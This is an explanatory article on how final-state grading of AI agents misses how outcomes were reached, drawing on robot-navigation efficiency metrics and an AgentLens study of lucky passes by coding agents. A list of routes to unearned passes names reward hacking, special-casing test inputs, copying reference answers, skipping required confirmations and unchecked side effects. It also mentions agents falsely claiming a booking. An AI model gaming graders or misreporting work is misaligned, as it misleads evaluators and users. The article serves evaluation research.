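# What final-state grading cannot see about how an AI agent reached its outcome

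## How final-state grading works and what it leaves out

Final-state grading scores an AI agent by the state in which it leaves its working environment. An agent here is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files, query a database or move a mouse. It sees the result of each action before choosing the next. Developers and independent evaluators measure agents with benchmarks, which are collections of tasks with a fixed way of scoring each attempt. Most agent benchmarks check only the final state, such as whether the tests pass or the refund is in the database. The steps the agent took don't affect the score, so skilled work, a lucky guess and a broken rule can all earn the same mark.

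### Agents, tasks and trajectories

A task consists of an instruction, a starting point and a success criterion. The environment is everything the agent can act on, such as a code repository, an airline's booking system or a desktop computer. It is usually an isolated copy that the evaluator can reset after each attempt.

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, describes the interaction formally. The environment begins in a state s₀. The agent receives an observation, such as a screenshot, that shows only part of that state. It then chooses an action, such as clicking a point on the screen, which moves the environment to a new state s₁ and yields a new observation. The loop runs until the agent declares the task finished or impossible, or reaches a step limit (15 in the paper's experiments).

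A trajectory is the recorded sequence of actions and observations in one run. Many evaluators call it a transcript or a trace, and it normally includes any reasoning the model wrote down. A grader is the program, model or person that scores the end of the run. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, illustrates the difference between the transcript and the outcome with a flight booking. The agent may end the transcript by telling the customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome depends on whether the database contains a reservation.

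### The grader as a function of the last state

Let x stand for a trajectory and end(x) for the state in which it leaves the environment. Final-state grading means that the score depends on x only through that last state:

score(x) = g(end(x))

Here g is a fixed checking rule. If a second trajectory y ends in the same state as x, so that end(x) = end(y), then score(x) = g(end(x)) = g(end(y)) = score(y). The two runs must get the same score, even if one took four careful steps and the other took two hundred blind ones. When the task asks for an answer instead of a change to the environment, the answer takes the place of the last state, so two runs that give the same answer also get the same score. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* that a run in which the agent makes up a plausible value scores the same as one in which it computed that value.

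Comparing the environment before and after a run still depends only on where the run ended, because every run of a task starts from the same s₀. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *NFTBench*, tested this on agents that manage blockchain tokens. The owner of such a token can approve another account to transfer it. If an agent grants an approval it should not have granted and later revokes it, the final state shows no approval, even though someone else could have taken the token in the meantime. A grader that compared the two endpoints missed 239 of 254 such trajectories, while one that replayed the whole trajectory caught all 254. Final-state grading missed fewer failures in ordinary runs, 63 across 3,195 runs by the benchmark's 15 models.

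Final-state grading also misses errors because a grader checks only the parts of the final state that its author thought of. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, gives an example from AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps. The task is to send a payment request to each coworker who has not yet paid for a shared dinner. A correct run sends three requests, but the benchmark's tests also pass a run that sends the last one twice, leaving four, because they match requests to coworkers by recipient and don't count them. The extra request is recorded in the final state, so Abrich fixed the tests by adding a line that counts the new requests. A check like this can't detect a revoked approval if the final state holds no trace of it.

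Process review means judging a run by its trajectory, not just its final state, using fixed rules, a language model or a person. A grader can combine it with an end-state check. For example, the scoring formula in *AgentMercury* (2026), a system that generates business tasks for agents, uses both the final state and the trajectory. Government evaluators have begun to read trajectories alongside their outcome scores. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes this in *assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does so in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

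### What three kinds of benchmark inspect

The best-known design for code repair is *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which uses 2,294 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the problem and the project's code, and it produces a patch, meaning a set of edits. The evaluator applies the patch and runs tests that the project's developers wrote. At least one of these tests failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, and a median of 51 others check that the rest of the software still works. The model does not receive the tests for the fix with the task. Every test must pass, so a partial fix counts the same as no usable patch, as *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) points out.

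The customer-service benchmark *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) compares the shop's or airline's database at the end of a conversation with a single correct version. It also searches the agent's replies for facts the customer needed.

For computer use, the evidence is whatever the software has stored. Xie and colleagues wrote a separate checking script for each of their 369 tasks, drawing on 134 evaluation functions. After the agent stops, the script fetches the relevant data from the machine, such as a finished spreadsheet, or the browser's cookies if the task was to delete Amazon's. Some tasks earn partial credit. A newer benchmark, *OS-Omni* (2026), works similarly, checking things like the formulas in a saved spreadsheet, the filters in a mail program and the accounts in a budgeting application's database.

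These checks vary considerably in thoroughness, and a few look slightly beyond the environment. For example, τ-bench searches the agent's replies. But designers often deliberately exclude how the agent reached the result. *Terminal-World* (2026), a project that uses a language model to write checkers for command-line tasks, tells that model to verify only completion: "do not inspect the agent's messages or tool traces."

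### Why designers grade outcomes

Cost is the first reason to grade final states with code. Anthropic's guide lists speed, low price, objectivity and reproducibility among the strengths of code graders, while human graders are slow and expensive. Some of the work may already be done, as it was for Jimenez and colleagues, who reused tests that developers had written for their own purposes. Yao and colleagues put their effort into wording each task so that only one final database was possible, which let a simple comparison replace a human judge.

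Final-state grading is also repeatable. If the environment starts from a saved state and responds to each action in a fixed way, an evaluator can replay a run's actions, rebuild the final state and score it again. *AgentMercury* uses this method to separate grading from the original run. Human grading can be less consistent, because a person reading a two-hundred-step trajectory may tire and two people may disagree.

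Designers most often argue for final-state grading on the grounds that it leaves agents free to choose their method, since there are many ways to fix a bug or format a document. Xie and colleagues criticised earlier computer-use benchmarks for assuming one solution per task and so penalising correct alternatives. *DynSTEER* (2026), a paper about evaluating trajectories, makes the same criticism of trajectory graders that match a run against one reference path. Anthropic's engineers found that checking for a particular sequence of tool calls made their tests brittle, because agents regularly found valid approaches that the designers had not anticipated. They advise that it is often better to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took." An outcome check needs no reference path, so an agent can pass using a better method than the designers knew.

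The agent is free to choose how it works, but it must still reach the expected final state. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5, working on a flight-booking task, found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result. The benchmark scored this as a failure because the result didn't match the one specified in advance.

Another advantage of outcome grading is that it does not rely on the agent's account of what it did. An agent that claims to have made a booking when it hasn't will fail a database check, even though someone reading its final message could well believe the claim.

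### Two ways for the score to be wrong

Call the work in a run sound if the agent did the intended task in an acceptable way, or did so up to a small or final error. Setting soundness against the grader's verdict gives four cases:

| | Grader passes the run | Grader fails the run |
|---|---|---|
| Work was sound | Earned pass | False penalty |
| Work was unsound | False credit | Deserved fail |

False credit is a pass for a run that did not do the intended task in an acceptable way. The term does not imply that the agent meant to cheat. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, took a similar view of cheating in a 2025 note on agent evaluations. It said that the validity of a measurement depends on whether a solution violated the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model intended or understood. A lucky guess makes the measurement less valid, just as a stolen answer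 does.

A false penalty is a fail given to a run whose work was sound except for a small or final error. Suppose a support agent identifies the customer's problem and verifies the customer's identity, but then fails to process the refund. A fail is a fair description of the result, since the customer has no refund, but a poor description of the agent. As Anthropic notes, this agent is meaningfully better than one that fails at once, and a pass-or-fail score gives both the same grade.

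Both errors can be present in a set of results without leaving any mark on the total. Suppose an evaluator gives an agent 100 runs. The grader passes 60 and fails 40. Someone then reads all 100 trajectories and finds that 10 of the passes were unsound and that 8 of the failed runs were sound until the last step. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 50 | 8 | 58 |
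| Unsound | 10 | 32 | 42 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The pass rate (60%) is close to the share of sound runs (58%) only because two kinds of grading error happen to nearly cancel. One in six passes was unearned, and one in five fails came at the end of sound work. In total, eighteen runs received a verdict that does not match the work.

Nobody could have worked out the number of sound runs from the 60% alone. That number is 60, minus the false credits, plus the false penalties. There can be 0 to 60 false credits and 0 to 40 false penalties, so the number of sound runs could be anything from 0 to 100. A second agent with 60 passes would tie with the first on a leaderboard, but if 30 of those passes were unsound and 2 of its fails were sound, it would have done sound work in only 32 runs.

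Running the agent more times gives a more precise pass rate, but it doesn't help the evaluator learn how often the agent should have passed. With 100 independent runs, the standard error of a 60% pass rate is about 5 percentage points; with 10,000 runs, it is about half a point.

Changes in the score are just as hard to interpret. If the developer trains the agent to admit that it is stuck instead of taking its 10 unsound routes, the pass rate drops to 50%, even though the agent still solves every task it solved soundly before. If the developer instead fixes the last-step errors, the rate rises to 68%, but it would rise by the same amount if the agent learned to fool the grader on eight more tasks.

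### Routes that can hide behind a pass

Some false credit is reward hacking, which means obtaining the score by exploiting how the grader computes it instead of doing the task. Other unsound passes involve no exploit at all. The main kinds of route are these:

- By chance, the agent guesses, or makes two mistakes that cancel out, and ends in the expected state.
- Through repeated attempts, the agent tries one variation after another until something passes, without learning why the earlier ones failed.
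- With outputs fitted to the test, the agent writes code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected results for them, a trick known as special-casing.
- Given access to the answer, the agent finds a reference solution in its files or on the internet and copies it.
- By breaking procedure, the agent reaches the right state but skips a step that the rules require, such as asking a customer to confirm a charge.
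- While doing harm outside the inspected state, the agent completes the task and also deletes, exposes or pays for something that no check covers.

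## Robot navigation: weighting success by the length of the path

Robotics researchers encountered the limits of final-state grading years before language models began to operate computers. In embodied navigation, a robot, usually simulated, must find its way through an unfamiliar building to a set of coordinates or an object such as a refrigerator. If the score depends only on where the robot stops, a robot that searches every room first gets the same score as one that drives straight to the goal. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018) presents a working group's recommendations, including a single score that combines reaching the goal with the length of the route.

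### Success weighted by path length

The working group first defined what counts as reaching the goal. Some earlier tests ended an episode (one attempt) as soon as the robot came near enough. Anderson and colleagues objected that a robot could then succeed by stumbling on the goal without recognising it. They required the robot to issue an action, DONE, and judged its position at that moment, "not at some favorable preceding time." By default, the robot succeeds if it is then within twice its own body width of the goal.

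The score is called success weighted by path length, or SPL:

SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ · ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

The sum runs over the N test episodes. For episode i, Sᵢ is 1 if the robot succeeded and 0 if it failed, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest path from start to goal, and pᵢ is the length of the path the robot took. A failed episode scores 0, while a successful one scores 1 if the robot took the shortest path and 0.5 if it travelled twice as far. The maximum in the denominator keeps the ratio from exceeding 1 when a robot stops just inside the success radius after travelling slightly less than ℓᵢ.

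Anderson and colleagues work through three cases:

| Episodes that succeed | Path taken in those episodes | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| Half | The shortest | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| All | Twice the shortest | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Half | Twice the shortest | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |

SPL is the success rate multiplied by the average path efficiency of the successful episodes. A robot that takes the shortest path whenever it arrives but fails to arrive half the time scores 0.5, and so does a robot that always arrives but drives twice as far as necessary. The score alone therefore doesn't distinguish failed trips from long routes, a difference that would matter to someone waiting for a delivery.

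Reporting the success rate next to SPL removes the ambiguity, and researchers still do this. Mirghasemi and Taheri (2026), in *F2A-ObjectNav*, tested an object-finding robot in three simulators. In one, RoboTHOR, it had a success rate of 0.40 and an SPL of 0.22; in another, ProcTHOR, it had 0.44 and 0.37. Dividing SPL by the success rate gives an average efficiency of 0.55 for successful runs in RoboTHOR and 0.84 in ProcTHOR. (With 25 episodes in each simulator, those averages rest on ten and eleven successes.)

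A robot usually can't achieve a perfect SPL, because the evaluator computes the shortest path from a map that the robot doesn't have. Anderson and colleagues expected 0.5 to be a good result in a complex, unfamiliar building, and suggested measuring people's SPL on each dataset for comparison. SPL also gives the same score to a robot that picks the right corridor by luck as to one that worked out where to go.

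### Known faults

In *ObjectNav Revisited*, Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues (2020) listed several problems with SPL that they thought specialists understood but others might not. One is that SPL treats all failures alike. A robot that travels 30 metres and stops just outside the success radius scores 0, as does one that never moves.

This all-or-nothing success term also makes the score noisy. Suppose a robot drives nearly the same route every time, with an efficiency of 0.9, but small wheel errors leave it just inside the radius in half the episodes and just outside in the rest. Each episode then scores either 0.9 or 0. If e is the efficiency and q the chance of stopping inside the radius, the variance of an episode's score is e²q(1−q). Here the standard deviation is 0.45, so an evaluator would need about 2,000 episodes to bring the standard error of the average down to 0.01.

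Turning on the spot adds nothing to the length of the path, so SPL doesn't penalise it. A robot can turn a full circle to look around before every move and still get a perfect score. Batra and colleagues saw some merit in ignoring rotation, since distance can be compared between robots with different controls, but they noted that counting actions or measuring energy would account for the spinning.

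SPL also depends on how long the routes are. A two-metre detour lowers a perfect score to 0.5 on a two-metre route but only to 0.91 on a twenty-metre route. Batra and colleagues therefore advise against comparing SPL across datasets whose shortest paths differ much in length. For the same reason, the robot's higher efficiency in ProcTHOR than in the other simulator Mirghasemi and Taheri tested need not mean that it drove better there.

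### SoftSPL and completion time

Datta, Maksymets and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating Egocentric Localization for More Realistic Point-Goal Navigation Agents*, replaced the success term with a measure of progress. If d₀ is the robot's distance from the goal at the start and d₁ its distance at the end, the score for an episode is:

SoftSPL = (1 − d₁/d₀) · ℓ / max(p, ℓ)

A robot that covers 90% of the distance to the goal by an efficient route scores about 0.9, whether or not it stops inside the success radius. The progress term is negative if the robot ends farther from the goal than it started.

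Datta and colleagues needed this because they had taken away the perfect location sensor that earlier simulated robots relied on. Their robots had to estimate their own position and often stopped in slightly the wrong place. Four of the agents they tested, in simulated homes with error-free movement, show how differently the measures can rank the same behaviour (the efficiency column is SPL divided by success rate):

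| Agent | Success rate | SPL | Efficiency when successful | SoftSPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No location information | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.97 | 0.726 |
| Classic mapping and planning | 0.708 | 0.478 | 0.68 | 0.584 |
| Learned estimate of own movement | 0.535 | 0.508 | 0.95 | 0.813 |
| Perfect location sensor | 0.948 | 0.866 | 0.91 | 0.865 |

The agent with no location information scored very poorly on SPL, but it drove fairly directly towards the goal and ended an average of 1.6 metres away. *Realistic PointGoal Navigation via Auxiliary Losses and Information Bottleneck* (2021) suggests reading SPL in this setting as a measure of how well a robot knows its own position, and SoftSPL as a measure of how well it navigates.

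The classic agent reached the goal more often than the agent with learned movement estimates, yet had the lower SPL, because its hand-written rules for picking the next waypoint, and an occasional random action to free itself when stuck, lengthened its routes. On SoftSPL it even ranks below the agent with no location information, which reached the goal one time in ten. SoftSPL therefore can't replace the success rate for anyone who needs the robot to arrive. (The section "Sound work that fails at the last step" takes up partial credit more generally.)

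The completion-time measure of Yokoyama, Ha and Batra (2021), in *Success Weighted by Completion Time*, deals with turning. It has the same form as SPL but uses time:

SCT = S · T / max(C, T)

C is the time the robot took, and T is the shortest time in which a robot that moves the same way could have reached the goal. Spinning and pausing now lower the score because they add to C.

The fastest route may also differ from the shortest one. The shortest path around furniture runs close to the corners, and a robot that follows it has to stop, pivot and start again. Robots in the study could move at 0.25 metres per second and turn at 10 degrees per second, so pivoting through a right angle takes nine seconds, long enough to drive 2.25 metres. A robot that can steer while moving can save time by taking a wider curve, although the extra distance lowers its SPL. On a real robot, Yokoyama and colleagues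 found that an agent allowed to drive in curves was 35% faster than one that had to stop and pivot, with the same top speeds. However, T is harder to calculate than a shortest path because it depends on the robot's speeds and starting direction. Yokoyama and colleagues had to write a planning algorithm to approximate it.

### Passing the goal without stopping

Oracle success rate relaxes the stopping rule. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) defines it for robots that follow written directions. An episode counts as a success if the robot enters the success radius at any moment, even if it then drives away. The name comes from imagining an oracle that tells the robot when to stop.

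Plain success depends only on the robot's last position, while oracle success depends on the whole trajectory. If a robot has an oracle success rate of 70% and a plain success rate of 50% (invented figures), then in one episode out of five it came close enough to the goal but failed to stop there. The survey attributes a large gap to difficulty in learning when to stop. The gap is weaker evidence about whether the robot had learned the way, since a robot that wanders through every room will pass near the goal sooner or later. Path length helps to distinguish wandering from following a learned route.

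### Counting steps in software

Software agents cover no distance, so evaluators count steps or actions and compare the count with a reference run. Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025), in *OSWorld-Human*, did this for every task in OSWorld, the desktop benchmark described in the previous section. Two computer science students worked out the fewest actions a person would need for each task, checked each other's lists, and confirmed that the actions passed the benchmark's own grader. The resulting Weighted Efficiency Score (WES) has two factors:

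WES = [(1/n) Σ rₜ · hₜ/aₜ] · (1 − f/L)

For task t, rₜ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, hₜ is the human step count and aₜ is the agent's. The bracketed term is SPL measured in steps instead of metres, except that an agent can score above 1 by taking fewer steps than the human. The other factor penalises agents that take many steps to fail. In it, f is the average number of steps in failed runs and L is the step limit.

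Among 16 agents with published trajectories, the best had a success rate of 41.4% and a WES of 15.6%. Some agents ranked differently by WES than by success rate. For example, UI-TARS-72B-DPO succeeded less often than Agent S2 running on Claude 3.7 (23.7% versus 34.5%) but had a higher WES (11.0% versus 6.6%). In a separate timing study, Agent S2 passed a task that required setting up a restricted user account, but it used all 50 of its allotted steps and took more than 40 minutes. The human reference for operating-system tasks averages 3.9 actions.

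Abhyankar and colleagues conclude that the leading agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary, but this overstates what they measured. They got 2.7 by dividing the 41.4% success rate by the 15.6% WES, which includes a penalty for slow failures. If failed runs used half the step limit on average, the score without that penalty would be 31.2%, and successful runs would have an average efficiency of about 75%. The 4.3 comes from a stricter reference that counts several human actions as one step if a person could do them all from a single view of the screen.

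### ARC-AGI-3 and the human baseline

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark of small puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, makes efficiency the main score and credits SPL as the inspiration. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and receives no instructions, so it has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. For each completed level, the scorer divides a human action count h by the agent's count a and squares the result:

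level score = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

*VISTA* (2026) reproduces this version from the official scorer; the benchmark's technical report applies the cap before squaring. An unfinished level scores 0. The human count comes from ten members of the public who tried each game for the first time. The designers rank those who finished a level by their number of actions and use the upper-median player's count, such as that of the third best of five.

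Squaring penalises extra actions more heavily than SPL does. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25%, where SPL would give 50%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. The designers wanted to penalise agents that try options blindly until something works. They also gave later levels more weight, partly because players can sometimes pass early ones by chance.

A score on ARC-AGI-3 measures a model together with its harness, the software that passes observations and notes to the model between turns. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with the foundation's standard harness. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the same model reached 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness. *ARC Prize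 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since reached 100% with such a harness.

The score also leaves out much of the effort, because only moves that affect the game count as actions. Reasoning and internal tool calls are not counted. The 62.7% run cost $26,000. An agent that thinks for an hour before making ten good moves gets the same score as one that makes them immediately.

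### Open tasks have no known shortest path

An evaluator with a map of a building can compute the shortest path through it. The minimum can also be computed for some puzzles. *Witness* (2026), another set of games without instructions, scores agents against both a human count and the true minimum. This is much harder for a request to research the best knee surgeons in New York and put ten of them in a spreadsheet, because there are many acceptable results and many ways to reach each one, on websites that change from week to week.

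Jang, Koh and colleagues (2026) considered using success weighted by path length (SPL) for *Odysseys*, their benchmark of 200 long web tasks, but rejected it because they didn't know the minimum number of steps for each task. Instead, they measured trajectory efficiency, which is the share of a task's requirements that the agent meets divided by the number of steps it takes, averaged over all tasks. Each task has about six requirements, and a language model checks whether the run meets them.

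| Model | Tasks fully completed | Average share of requirements met | Average steps | Trajectory efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 44.5% | 68.9% | 81.3 | 1.06% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.5% | 55.4% | 64.4 | 1.15% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.5% | 38.4% | 41.7 | 1.12% |

Jang and colleagues describe 1.15% as evidence that agents are inefficient, but without a reference run there is no natural ceiling to compare it with. An agent that met every requirement in 15 steps, about the fewest in which any model fully completed a task, would score only 6.7%. The measure also favours agents that do a little and stop. GPT-5.4-mini scores higher than Opus 4.6 on efficiency, though it completes less than a quarter as many tasks.

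What counts as a step also varies between models and benchmarks. *Odysseys* counts each call to the model as one step, but GPT-5.4 takes an average of 2.03 actions per call, while Opus 4.6 always takes exactly one. GPT-5.4 averages about 130 actions per run, compared with 81 for Opus 4.6. *MyPCBench* (2026) uses the same efficiency formula but counts every executed action as a step, so its results aren't comparable with those of *Odysseys*.

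A reference run gives a length to compare the agent's run against, but only for one way of doing the task. Abhyankar and colleagues mostly kept scripts out of their human reference runs because they thought a typical user wouldn't write one. But an agent may well write one. In the surgeon task, GPT-5.4 filled the whole spreadsheet with a single paste. Other references are conventions. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) sets its target for a maze game at 70% of the step limit and calls this a pragmatic threshold, not a calibrated human baseline.

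### Why checking counts as waste

A minimal reference run contains only actions that change something. When an agent reopens a saved file to check whether its edit is there, it changes nothing, so the check lengthens the run without bringing the agent closer to the goal.

Suppose a task needs ten steps, and an agent that never checks its work succeeds 80% of the time. Its expected score under an SPL-style measure is 0.80. If two checking steps raise its success rate to 90%, its expected score falls to 0.90 × 10/12 = 0.75, although it now fails half as often. To break even, the checks would have to raise the success rate to 96%. With a squared ratio, as in ARC-AGI-3, no improvement from 80% would be enough. (ARC-AGI-3 itself is more lenient than this, because the human players' own exploration is part of the baseline and an agent can check its reasoning for free.)

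Weighting success by path length also penalizes exploration. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) compared web agents' step counts with those of human reference runs, using only tasks that the agent completed. OpenAI's Operator took 2.6 times as many steps as the reference because it explored each site extensively. Other agents took about as many steps as the reference, but they tended to commit to one approach and get stuck in dead ends. The comparison excludes those failures, so the less careful agents look more efficient.

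Some checks save more steps than they take. Jang and colleagues observed Opus 4.6 searching a page for a keyword, finding no match and moving on, which takes one step and can save many. But a step count gives a useful check the same weight as a blind retry. Process scores for code repair, covered in the next section, by contrast count missing verification as a weakness.

Efficiency scores can also reward the wrong kind of shortcut. ARC-AGI-3 caps the score for each level at 115% so that one level can't distort the average if an agent finds a two-action exploit where people need twenty actions. The exploit still earns more credit than an ordinary human solution. In customer service, an agent that skips a required confirmation saves a step, and so scores higher than one that asks for it.

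## Lucky passes among agents that repair software

Instead of only counting steps, some evaluators of coding agents work out what each step was for. Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, did this for agents that fix bugs in open-source Python projects. They scored 1,136 runs that had passed the benchmark's tests and classed 122 of them (10.7%) as lucky passes. A lucky pass is one that the agent reached through a weak process, such as retrying blindly or never checking the fix. (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) gave the name *AgentLens* to a different benchmark two months later.)

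Sahoo and colleagues collected 2,614 trajectories from eight models on 60 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that human reviewers had screened. The models worked through OpenHands, an open-source program that lets a model read files, edit them and run commands. The method needs several passing trajectories for a task as a reference, and only 47 tasks had enough, which left 1,815 trajectories. The results therefore exclude the tasks that agents rarely solved.

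### From a log of actions to a score

The program first labels each action as exploration (reading and searching), implementation (editing the source code), verification (testing or checking) or orchestration (planning and bookkeeping). The right label can depend on context, so the rules also depend on whether the agent has already edited the source code and whether the file is a test. To check the labels, five software engineers and two language models labelled 200 actions. They reached a consensus on 192, and the program's labels matched the consensus on 93.8% of those.

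Next, the program merges five passing runs of the same task into a tree that shows the routes they took to a passing patch. Runs that begin with the same actions share a path, which branches where their actions differ. Two actions count as the same if, for instance, they edit the same function or read overlapping parts of a file.

The program then compares another run with the tree on four measures, each of which runs from 0 to 100:

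| Measure | What it captures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of the tree's steps that the run also took | 0.15 |
| Order | How closely the run follows the sequence of the best-matching branch | 0.20 |
| Coherence | Forward moves compared with backward moves and blind retries | 0.30 |
| Timing | Whether the mix of the four kinds of action in each third of the run resembles the tree's | 0.35 |

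The weighted sum is the combined score, f. Coherence is the only measure of the four that ignores the reference runs:

coherence = 100 · F/(F + B) · (1 − r/T)

F is the number of forward moves, such as from exploration to implementation, and B is the number of backward moves, such as from verification to exploration. T is the total number of transitions between actions, and r is the number of blind retries, in which the agent repeats nearly the same action.

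This formula penalises some ordinary debugging. Suppose an agent reads the code, edits it and runs a test that fails, then reads further, edits again and passes the test. It has made four forward moves and one backward move, so its coherence score is 80. An agent that reads, edits and stops without testing gets a coherence score of 100. The other measures can lower the second agent's total only if the reference runs contain tests.

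Sahoo and colleagues sort passes into tiers using a second score, q, which includes ten points for passing. They call a pass lucky if its q is below 47. The boundary comes from a pilot study of 278 separate runs, where 46.4 best separated passes from fails.

### One pass in ten

Of the 1,136 passes, 229 (20.2%) were ideal, 785 (69.1%) were solid and 122 (10.7%) were lucky. A set of rules then sorted the lucky passes into five categories:

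| Category | Share of lucky passes | Average steps | Average wasted steps | Runs with no verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute-force convergence | 34.4% | 35.6 | 19.6 | 40% |
| Incomplete implementation | 33.6% | 12.1 | 1.2 | 44% |
| Minimal and unverified | 15.6% | 3.2 | 0 | 100% |
| Divergent but valid | 12.3% | 15.5 | 0.7 | 13% |
| Excessive exploration | 4.1% | 50.4 | 3.2 | 20% |

In brute-force convergence, the agent tries one thing after another until something works. An incomplete implementation is a partial fix that passes because the tests don't cover the rest of the problem. In a minimal and unverified pass, the agent takes at most eight steps and doesn't check its fix. A divergent but valid pass is a coherent solution that doesn't look like the reference runs.

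All five cases of excessive exploration came from GPT-4.1. In one, the task was to add a single argument to a line of code in the web framework Django. By step 43, the agent had made the edit and passed the relevant tests, but it took 57 more steps, rereading the same directories. The run used 2.6 million tokens.

Where blind retries occurred, they wasted an average of 11.4 steps in lucky runs and 2.7 in ideal runs. But the other kinds of waste were more common in ideal runs. For example, 48% of ideal runs contained a regression loop, in which the agent returns to an earlier stage of the work, compared with 18% of lucky runs. Multiplying how often each kind of waste occurred by the average number of steps it wasted gives about 13 wasted steps per ideal run and 7 per lucky run. Sahoo and colleagues attribute the higher frequencies to the fact that ideal runs tend to be longer and more thorough.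 Even so, only the brute-force third of lucky passes can be described as chaotic.

In the breakdown by category, only 57 of the 122 lucky passes (47%) contained no verification at all, although the program flagged 94.3% of them for missing verification.

Lucky rates varied widely between models. In the table below, quality rank is based on the average q of each model's passing runs. The last column, calculated from the published counts, treats every lucky pass as a fail.

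| Model | Pass rate | Pass-rate rank | Quality rank | Lucky share of passes | Pass rate without lucky passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 87.9% | 1 | 2 | 0.5% | 87.4% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% | 2 | 1 | 1.0% | 85.9% |
| Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 3 | 6 | 18.7% | 62.8% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 64.6% | 4 | 7 | 19.4% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.9% | 5 | 8 | 23.2% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 45.9% | 6 | 5 | 15.3% | 38.8% |
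| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9% | 7 | 4 | 7.6% | 39.6% |
| GPT-4o | 34.9% | 8 | 3 | 4.1% | 33.5% |

Ranking the models by quality instead of pass rate changes every model's position, and GPT-4o rises from last to third. Discounting the lucky passes changes the order much less. Only GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 2.5 Pro swap places, and Opus 4.6 stays third despite losing more than 14 points.

Sahoo and colleagues checked whether GPT-4o rose only because it solved easier tasks, where a tidy run is more likely. The quality ranking did not change when they compared the models on just the 22 tasks that every model solved at least once, though they caution that these tasks don't span the full range of difficulty. GPT-4o's failing runs also scored well, averaging 47.1, so it seems to work tidily whether or not it succeeds.

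Quality scores are a poor guide to competence. Sonnet 4.5's failing runs averaged 57.7, higher than the 54.7 average for GPT-4.1's passing runs, even though the passing runs received a ten-point bonus.

### Lucky or merely unusual?

The reference routes are passing runs, and some of them are lucky. In 30 of the 47 tasks, at least one lucky pass was among the runs that could go into the tree. When Sahoo and colleagues rebuilt the trees without lucky passes, the lucky rate rose from 8.3% to 9.2%, so including them makes the method slightly too lenient. The choice of reference runs matters more, since rescoring the same passes against a different selection lowered the rate from the published 10.7% to 8.3%.

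*From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) proposes using the developers' own fix as the reference instead. It judges a run by whether the agent finds the evidence needed for an equivalent fix, such as where the fault is and how the program behaves when it runs. An agent could then take a route that no earlier run had taken without losing credit.

Sahoo and colleagues chose the weights in f that best separated passes from fails in the pilot study, and they set the lucky boundary in q by the same criterion. A lucky pass is therefore a pass that resembles a fail. The agent may have worked badly, but no score of this kind sorts runs perfectly, so some sound passes will be labelled lucky. Given one random pass and one random fail from the main study, f ranks the pass higher 76.6% of the time. Comparing each run with its most similar reference run did slightly better, at 80.5%, but it can't show where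 a run left the known routes.

The divergent but valid passes show that grading a run by its resemblance to a reference can penalize sound work. In one, GPT-5.2-Codex was repairing Sphinx, a tool for writing documentation. It reproduced the bug, changed the order in which the program applied its filters, and confirmed that the fix worked. The run wasn't lucky in the ordinary sense, but it scored 37 because it overlapped with only 11% of the reference tree. Removing all 15 such passes lowers the overall rate to 9.4% and leaves the models in the same order.

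Some minimal and unverified passes don't look like luck either. On one task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, Opus 4.6 produced six lucky passes, all minimal and unverified. Luck is unlikely to repeat that often, so an agent that fixes the same bug six times in a few steps probably knows how to fix it. Skipping the tests might still be unwise, since the habit could fail on a harder bug.

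A single task in Requests, a library for web requests, accounts for 16 of the 122 lucky passes, and the grader may be at fault. Sahoo and colleagues describe a passing run by GPT-5.3-Codex that wrote a script to reproduce the bug but never edited the library. They also list a passing run by GPT-4.1 on the same task as having made no edit. SWE-bench's tests should fail on unrepaired code, so either the logs omit an edit or the grader passed code that was never fixed. If the grader was wrong, these passes give credit for repairs that were never made, which is a more basic error than crediting a repair reached by an untidy route.

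The rules labelled the GPT-5.3-Codex run an incomplete implementation. That category is the most serious because it suggests the patch is wrong, but the evidence for it is indirect. The 41 runs in it overlapped with an average of 16.7% of the reference tree, and no person assigned or checked the categories. Low overlap can mean the agent fixed only part of the problem, or that it found a shorter way to solve it.

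### When a correct patch is not enough

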